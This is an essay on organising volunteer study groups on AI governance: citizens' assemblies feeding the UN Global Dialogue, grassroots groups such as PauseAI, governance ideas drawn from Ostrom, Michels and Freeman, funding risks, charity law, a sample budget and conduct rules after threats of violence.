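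The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, gave every government an equal seat and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The white paper that Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls on the leaders of such talks to create "docking points", set places where delegates would hear and consider the conclusions of public deliberations. It also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and the institutions that would connect them to the talks.

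Community assemblies come closest of the five schemes to a commons think tank, because anybody could convene a local meeting. allai.events' *Community Assembly Toolkit Co-design* describes them as independently organised gatherings where people learn about AI, discuss it and choose messages to pass on. The organisers planned to write a toolkit for the assemblies in October 2026. Davies's *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (2026) distinguishes three formats.

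| Format | Length | People | Recruitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community conversation | 1.5 to 3 hours | Whoever attends | Open invitation | Notes of questions or views |
| Community assembly | 4 to 16 hours | 15 to 50 | Invitations aimed at diversity | Individual and shared views, with actions |
| Citizens' assembly | 30 to 40 hours | 30 to 100 | Lottery | A report with recommendations |

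Davies tried an even shorter version of the first format with 31 members of a Women's Institute, a local women's club, in the English village of Randwick. They chose pictures that matched their feelings about AI, watched a demonstration, heard a five-minute talk on possible futures and discussed themes such as work and education. He had planned a vote on the most important messages, but the one-hour session ran out of time. Instead, members wrote their messages on cards, and 15 handed one in.

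Davies's account of his mistakes is the most useful part. He built the first activity around pictures without considering that several members had poor eyesight. He put fears before hopes so that people would not leave frightened, and one member told him this made the talk too positive. He also asked the groups to imagine gradual progress, which some took as pressure to accept AI. Davies has years of experience and was trying to be balanced, but he still received these complaints, so a volunteer running a first session should expect similar ones and ask for them.

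Five minutes on all the possible futures of AI is too short to examine whether people could lose control of it. A group that wanted views on that question would need the longer community assembly. A commons think tank could write a four-hour session for the toolkit, with statements from one researcher who thinks the danger is serious and one who does not, and a few questions that members answer in writing before and after. If 20 local groups used the same session, the think tank could compare their results, which it could not do with single meetings on different questions.

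The organisers hope that hundreds of assemblies will feed into the next Dialogue, but Connected by Data (2026) acknowledged that the Citizens' Track on AI had no dedicated budget for its next steps at the end of July 2026. The track's website lists about thirty supporting organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Many of them study or run public participation for a living, so their support is weak evidence that governments will listen.

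The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, the Dialogue's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek agreement among governments on priorities for international AI governance. The outcome will feed into a UN review in September 2027. Local groups could study what those priorities should be, but they would probably have to finish by March to leave time for someone to compile their results.

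Whoever compiles the assemblies' messages will have a lot of influence. If 300 assemblies each sent five messages, the organisers would have to reduce 1,500 messages to a few pages that a delegate might read. They would also have to decide which assemblies were genuine, since a company or campaign could report fifty meetings that never happened or that only its own supporters attended. Davies considered asking for photographs but concluded that they prove little. Neighbouring groups could reduce the risk by sending an observer to one another's assemblies and publishing a short note on who came and what they heard.

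Governments have not agreed to act on the summary, even if it is perfect. In the consultations before the first Dialogue, only governments put building capacity in countries first, while most other kinds of respondent put safety first. A think tank could use that difference to test the docking points. It could record governments' stated positions before May 2027, list the assemblies' main messages, and check whether the final text contained anything the assemblies had asked for and the governments had not.

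## Money, rules and control inside the organisation

A group that plans to check governments' promises in May 2027 needs money to last until then, and somebody to decide how to spend it. Its members can lose control to the funders or to whoever decides the spending. The best evidence on this comes from grassroots AI groups, most of which organised themselves, unlike the citizens' panels, but nearly all of these groups are campaigns rather than think tanks.

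### The groups that exist

The fullest list of grassroots AI safety groups is in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026). The groups wrote most of the entries themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims. Gates had also founded an advocacy group, Humans in Control, and was arguing for more money for the field. The list is therefore more reliable on which groups are active than on what they have achieved.

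PauseAI is a federation. PauseAI Global coordinates local groups that share a mission, values and a message, while PauseAI US operates separately. The figures for the British branch come from *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 post by the branch's director, Joseph Miller. Torchbearer Community asks its members to contact legislators personally. The Center for Democratic AI is an American charity that wants the public to help shape AI policy.

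| Group | People | Money | Main activity | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Groups in 17 countries and a paid executive team | Donations, grants and merchandise | Protests, publicity and training volunteers | Mainly to update its own policy proposal |
| PauseAI UK | A director, a deputy and about 20 regular volunteers | About £100,000 a year | Protests and meetings with politicians | Occasional briefings for MPs |
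| PauseAI US | Volunteer-led groups in 20 cities | Donations and grants | Lobbying and protests | Not a main activity |
| Pull The Plug | About 300 members | Dues, foundations and individuals | Direct action | Not a main activity |
| Torchbearer Community | Unclear | Unclear | Contacting legislators | Not a main activity |
| Center for Democratic AI | Unclear | Donations | Education and advocacy | Policy papers and a policy tracker |

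Only the Center for Democratic AI treats research as one of its main activities. In August 2026 it published an overview of environmental rights in the 50 states, a summary of data breaches, and a commentary on Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for an AI wealth fund. It is therefore the closest of the six to a commons think tank, although these papers dealt with everyday harms and economic policy, not loss of control. It also promotes a set of principles and offers advocacy templates.

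In an undated roadmap, PauseAI says it would hire an organiser first. With €200,000 it would add a social media director and a video maker, and it would add a policy director only at €600,000. This order is sensible for a campaign, but a study group would need somebody to find evidence and specialists long before it needed videos.

Membership figures are also a poor guide to how much work a group can do. PauseAI's roadmap lists more than 2,000 people in its online chat but only about 100 volunteers. In a reply to readers of *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller estimated that 20 people gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and that perhaps 100 reliably came to events. At three hours each, those 20 people would contribute 60 hours a month, less than half of a full-time job.

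### Work and reputation as a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for her work on how people manage resources that overuse could ruin, such as pastures and fisheries. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that protected such resources themselves, some for centuries, although many economists had assumed that only private owners or governments could. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a family could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Ostrom identified eight principles that these long-lasting arrangements tended to share.

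Any number of people can read a think tank's reports without using them up, but its members can use up one another's time and the group's reputation. Someone who starts five projects and finishes none wastes the other members' evenings, and one careless claim makes people less likely to believe the group's next report, however careful it is.

| Ostrom's principle | A possible rule for a group of 30 |
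|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of members, and a rule on who may use the group's name |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Anyone who proposes a study gives hours to it |
| People affected by the rules can change them | One vote per member, at least once a year |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Members check the reports and the accounts |
| Penalties that start small | A private word, then a published correction, then a ban on speaking for the group |
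| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Two uninvolved members hear both sides within a fortnight |
| Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise | Funders promise in writing to stay out of its decisions |
| Large systems built in layers | Local groups choose their questions; a federation checks whatever appears under the shared name |

The comparison has limits. Ostrom's herders depended on their pasture and could not easily take their cows elsewhere, so they had a strong reason to obey the rules. A volunteer who dislikes a penalty can stop coming. Clear boundaries and good monitoring probably matter more to a volunteer group than punishment does.

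PauseAI shows how a name can become a badly managed commons. In September 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported that PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had split acrimoniously, and its author sided with Global. Both organisations kept the name, so each suffers from the other's mistakes and neither can discipline the other. In a federation of study groups, a central body could own the name and license it to local groups on published terms. That would give the central body a good deal of power, so local groups should elect the people who can withdraw a licence.

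### How a few people take over

The sociologist Robert Michels would have expected a few leaders to take control even under good rules. His *Political Parties* (1911) examined European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, which believed in equality but still had entrenched leaders. Michels reasoned that a large organisation needs full-time officials. These officials learn how everything works, run the newspaper and control the money, while most members are busy and grateful to leave the work to them. The leaders then start protecting the organisation, and their own positions in it, at the expense of its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy (rule by a few).

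Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a few leaders come to control any organisation, has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two parties regularly voted each other out of office. One reason was that union officers did not earn much more than printers, so a defeated leader could return to the trade without losing much. The case suggests that a think tank should not pay its coordinator far more than members earn elsewhere.

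PauseAI has moved in the direction Michels described. An older PauseAI page describes volunteer teams and national leaders who meet to coordinate their work. On a later page, an executive team of paid staff sets strategy and allocates resources. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, three unpaid board members, chaired by the founder, manage the funds of the Dutch foundation behind the movement. Under Dutch law a foundation has no members, so the volunteers have no legal right to vote the board out. This doesn't prove that volunteers lost power they once had, and a movement in 17 countries cannot decide everything in a chat room. But the board would control a commons think tank with this legal form, so an association, in which members elect the board, would suit it better.

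Having no leaders may not avoid the problem, even in a small group. Jo Freeman, an American feminist and political scientist, argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s about the women's liberation movement, that groups that refused to choose leaders had them anyway, in the form of friends who talked between meetings and arrived with their minds made up. Members could not remove these leaders because they held no official position. Journalists also picked spokeswomen for the groups, which resented these women but could not replace them. In a study group on AI, the hidden leaders would probably be the members who knew most about the technology or who ran the online chat.

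Michels described officials with too much formal power, while Freeman was concerned with groups of friends who held power nobody had given them. A group can guard against both problems by defining a few jobs in writing and limiting how long anyone can hold them. Officers might serve two years, with half of them leaving each year so that someone always knows where the records are. The meeting chair and press contact can change every few months. A coordinator needs longer to learn the job, but could have a fixed contract that members vote to renew. At least two people besides the coordinator should have access to the bank account, the website and the mailing list.

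Elections are a weak check when few people attend. If 12 of 30 members come to the annual meeting, seven friends can win every seat on an oversight committee. If the group instead draws three names by lot from all 30 members, the friends have only about a 13% chance of a majority. The committee would see every payment, gift and complaint, and report to the members in writing. Some of those drawn will know nothing about bookkeeping, so the committee needs the right to hire an accountant for a day. Publishing the accounts lets outsiders look for problems the committee misses.

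### Where the money comes from

| Source | Attraction | How it can bend the agenda | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' dues | No outsider can withdraw them | Keen members get the topics they like, and poorer people stay away | Let people pay what they can, with equal votes |
| Foundations | Large enough to pay a salary | The group studies whatever the next application asks about | Ask for general funding over two years |
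| Philanthropists tied to AI safety | They already care about the subject | A report that finds little danger may seem ungrateful | Send donors each report on the day the public gets it |
| AI companies | They have plenty of money | The group goes easy on the giver or hard on its rivals | Refuse gifts |
| Public grants | Published rules | Officials pay for reports about their own decisions | Keep the share small |

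Donors seldom need to ask for anything, because they choose groups that share their views. PauseAI's largest single funder, for example, is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose 2023 open letter calling for a pause inspired PauseAI's name. The two presumably agreed before the institute gave any money. As groups with other views close, a field can become biased without anyone applying pressure, and that bias would be hard to detect from inside any one group.

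Self-censorship is harder to prove. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026) argues that AI safety groups seldom criticise Anthropic because its leaders are roughly the field's only funder. The centre had just organised a public statement against Anthropic, and its claim about funding looks exaggerated, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving also fund work in the field. But a group with several possible funders may still worry about offending one of them.

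In *The Flood*, Leicht expected more of this money to come as AI companies went public and their employees became rich. He warned that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington were ready to use the employees' donations, and thought too much money flowing visibly to too few groups would provoke a backlash.

Humans First calls itself a conservative movement. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) calls that a lie, citing reports that the Center for AI Safety lent the group start-up money and that the centre's staff were the group's first listed employees. Townhall is a partisan outlet that opposes the group's aims, and a loan does not make later supporters insincere. Still, a new group with such a loan would be wise to disclose it before someone else does.

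Industry groups face the same suspicion. Build American AI, which gets some of its money from a political fund backed by AI investors, boasted of more than 500,000 grassroots supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar each. On the other side, Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, a campaign to pause AI, pays organisers $2,000 a week and names no donors. Paying organisers is not dishonest, but the public needs to know where the money comes from.

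An organisation can accept help from a company and still criticise it. PauseAI has received $10,000 a month in advertising from Google, through a scheme open to many charities, yet its supporters have protested outside Google DeepMind's offices. Help given under general rules is safer than a gift that an executive can decide to stop.

PauseAI UK lets donors stay anonymous to the public but vets those who give more than £10,000. It asks them where the money came from, whether they are acting for somebody else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. Its board then decides whether to accept the donation. Some donors have good reason to want secrecy, for example an AI company employee who fears retaliation. But outsiders have to trust a four-person board that includes the paid director.

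Secret gifts are a greater risk for a study body, because a donor who had bet against AI shares could profit from an alarming report. It would be safer to refuse secret gifts above a small sum, perhaps $500, and accept slower growth.

### Legal limits on campaigning

American and British charity law suits a study body better than a campaign. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code may not support or oppose any candidate. It may lobby on legislation, as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work. Most charities can instead choose a numerical limit of 20% of the first $500,000 they spend each year and smaller shares above that. Only a quarter of that limit can be spent on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that spends $100,000 can use $20,000 for lobbying, including up to $5,000 for public appeals.

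The numerical limit applies to spending, not unpaid hours, so it favours groups that rely on volunteers. Balanced research does not count as lobbying, even when it reaches a conclusion about a bill, provided it gives a full account of the facts and does not directly encourage readers to contact legislators. Most of a think tank's reports could meet that test.

A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without a fixed limit and need not publish its donors' names, but donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. Build American AI uses this form. A lay group has little reason to choose this form unless it wants to campaign.

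In England and Wales a charity cannot exist for a political purpose, which includes changing the law. It may campaign for a change in the law to support a charitable purpose such as education, but it may never support a party or candidate. "To help the public understand the risks and benefits of AI" would probably qualify as a charitable purpose, provided the group's material let readers make up their own minds, but "to win a pause in AI development" would not. Because of its political work, PauseAI UK is not a registered charity and cannot claim the tax relief that adds 25p to each pound a British taxpayer gives. Rules differ elsewhere. PauseAI Global has charitable tax status in the Netherlands, although its 2026 plan includes protests.

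### A first-year budget

Suppose 30 American volunteers want a half-time coordinator, one panel of 30 people over two weekends, and a few published reports. The coordinator would be the largest cost, and the budget of a small nonprofit that runs an online hub of AI safety resources offers a guide to it. The nonprofit spends about $100,000 a year on 1.25 salaried posts and other expenses such as hosting, so a full-time post costs it at most $80,000 and a half-time one at most $40,000.

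| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half-time coordinator | Half of $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Invitation letters | 6,700 at $1; a 3% response gives about 200 volunteers | $6,700 |
| Panel members' fees | 30 people, two weekends at $150 | $9,000 |
| Facilitators | Four people, four days at $300 | $4,800 |
| Room and meals | Four days at $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Childcare, travel and interpreters | $150 a panel member | $4,500 |
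| Reports | Specialist checks, design and hosting | $4,000 |
| Accounts, insurance and legal advice | Estimate | $4,000 |
| Reserve | Three months of the coordinator's pay | $10,000 |
| Total | | $89,000 |

The fees are somewhat higher than those paid by the Belgian AI panel and Austria's Climate Council, and far lower than those paid by the Good Council. The prices of letters, rooms and facilitators are estimates, and actual prices will vary a lot between towns.

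Dues cannot cover the budget. If all 30 members paid $5 a month, they would raise $1,800 a year, or 2% of the total. A group as large as Pull The Plug would raise $18,000 at the same rate, and covering the whole budget would take almost 1,500 members. The small reserve is valuable because it would pay the coordinator for three months, so the group could refuse a bad gift.

The panel costs $31,000, so leaving it out reduces the budget to $58,000. If the group also leaves out the coordinator and the reserve, it needs only $8,000, or about $22 a month from each member. This is probably the best first-year budget for most groups. They can publish two or three reports without owing anybody anything, then show those reports to funders when they ask for panel money.

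### How groups last or fail

Money from a single source can end abruptly. StakeOut.AI closed when no grant-maker would fund it, and PauseAI US came close to closing in 2024. It received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and had only enough money to last until the end of the year (Elmore, 2024, *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*). PauseAI UK depended on PauseAI Global, whose support was due to end in June 2026. Its first appeal raised about £5,000, against annual costs of £100,000.

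Gates adds that groups short of money can become too timid to act on their ambitions. *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* complains that many charitable funds exclude political organisations. This obstacle should mostly not affect a study body.

Local opponents of data centres have managed with much less money. Common Dreams' *Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement* counts 833 groups in 49 states with almost no institutional money, and reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. The article comes from a fund that supports such groups and so has a reason to praise them. These groups also have a building site to look at and a hearing date to prepare for. A group studying AI in general has neither, so it would benefit from announcing a publication date for each report as a deadline.

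Growth can be as hard to manage as decline. PauseAI's onboarding team invites each new volunteer to a one-to-one call. In one week of September 2026, 681 people signed up. Half-hour calls with all of them would have taken 340 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work for one person. A study group could instead hold one joint introduction a month and give each newcomer a task that fits into an evening, such as checking ten references.

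The people who stay can also end up with too much to do. PauseAI US asks for 5 to 15 unpaid hours a week in *Local Group Leader*, its advertisement for local organisers. Few people with children and a full-time job could do 15 hours a week for long. Splitting the work into jobs of about three hours a week would let more people take part, and a page of notes for each job would make it easier to replace someone who leaves.

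Groups also need to check what they publish, including claims about their own success. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter from more than 60 politicians criticising Google DeepMind over its safety commitments. Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to the next model. The letter may have helped, but Google may have already planned to give that access.

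Miller also reports that protest attendance has doubled about every seven months. The largest protest was the London march of about 300 people, but half of them represented Pull the Plug, so PauseAI UK's own following was probably growing more slowly than attendance. A checker who had not organised the march would be more likely to notice this difference.

Before a report is published, a member who did not work on it could trace every factual claim to its source. The group could also send any criticism of a company to that company a week before publication, so that it can point out errors, but the group would not seek its approval. Later corrections should go at the top of the report, with the date.

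### Conduct rules

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home brought scrutiny to both PauseAI and Stop AI, a more confrontational group. The accused man wrote 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years, or roughly one in 2,000 at the chat's average of 100 messages a day. Moderators could hardly have noticed him from how often he posted, so they need clear rules on what to look for and an easy way for other users to report worrying posts.

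An open chat also makes any visitor look like a member. A study group could limit its discussions to people on its membership list, so that it could truthfully say whether someone was a member.

In November 2025, a threat linked to a senior member of Stop AI put OpenAI's San Francisco offices into lockdown, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that the man had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI publicly denounced him and warned the authorities and AI companies. Doing so was embarrassing for the group but clearly right, because the people at risk needed to know.

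Ostrom's rule that first penalties should be small does not suit threats of violence. A group could immediately suspend a member who makes a threat and have two named officers tell the police and the possible target the same day. It should also forbid members to collect private addresses, since volunteers who track companies' promises need only office contacts. According to Transformer, the man accused of attacking Altman's home reportedly carried a document listing the addresses of other AI executives.

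The rules should distinguish despair from threats. The group exists to examine opinions such as the belief that AI will probably kill everyone. A member who can no longer sleep because of that belief needs a phone call from a friend. If members fear expulsion for admitting the belief or the distress, they may take their worries to people less likely to talk them out of violence.
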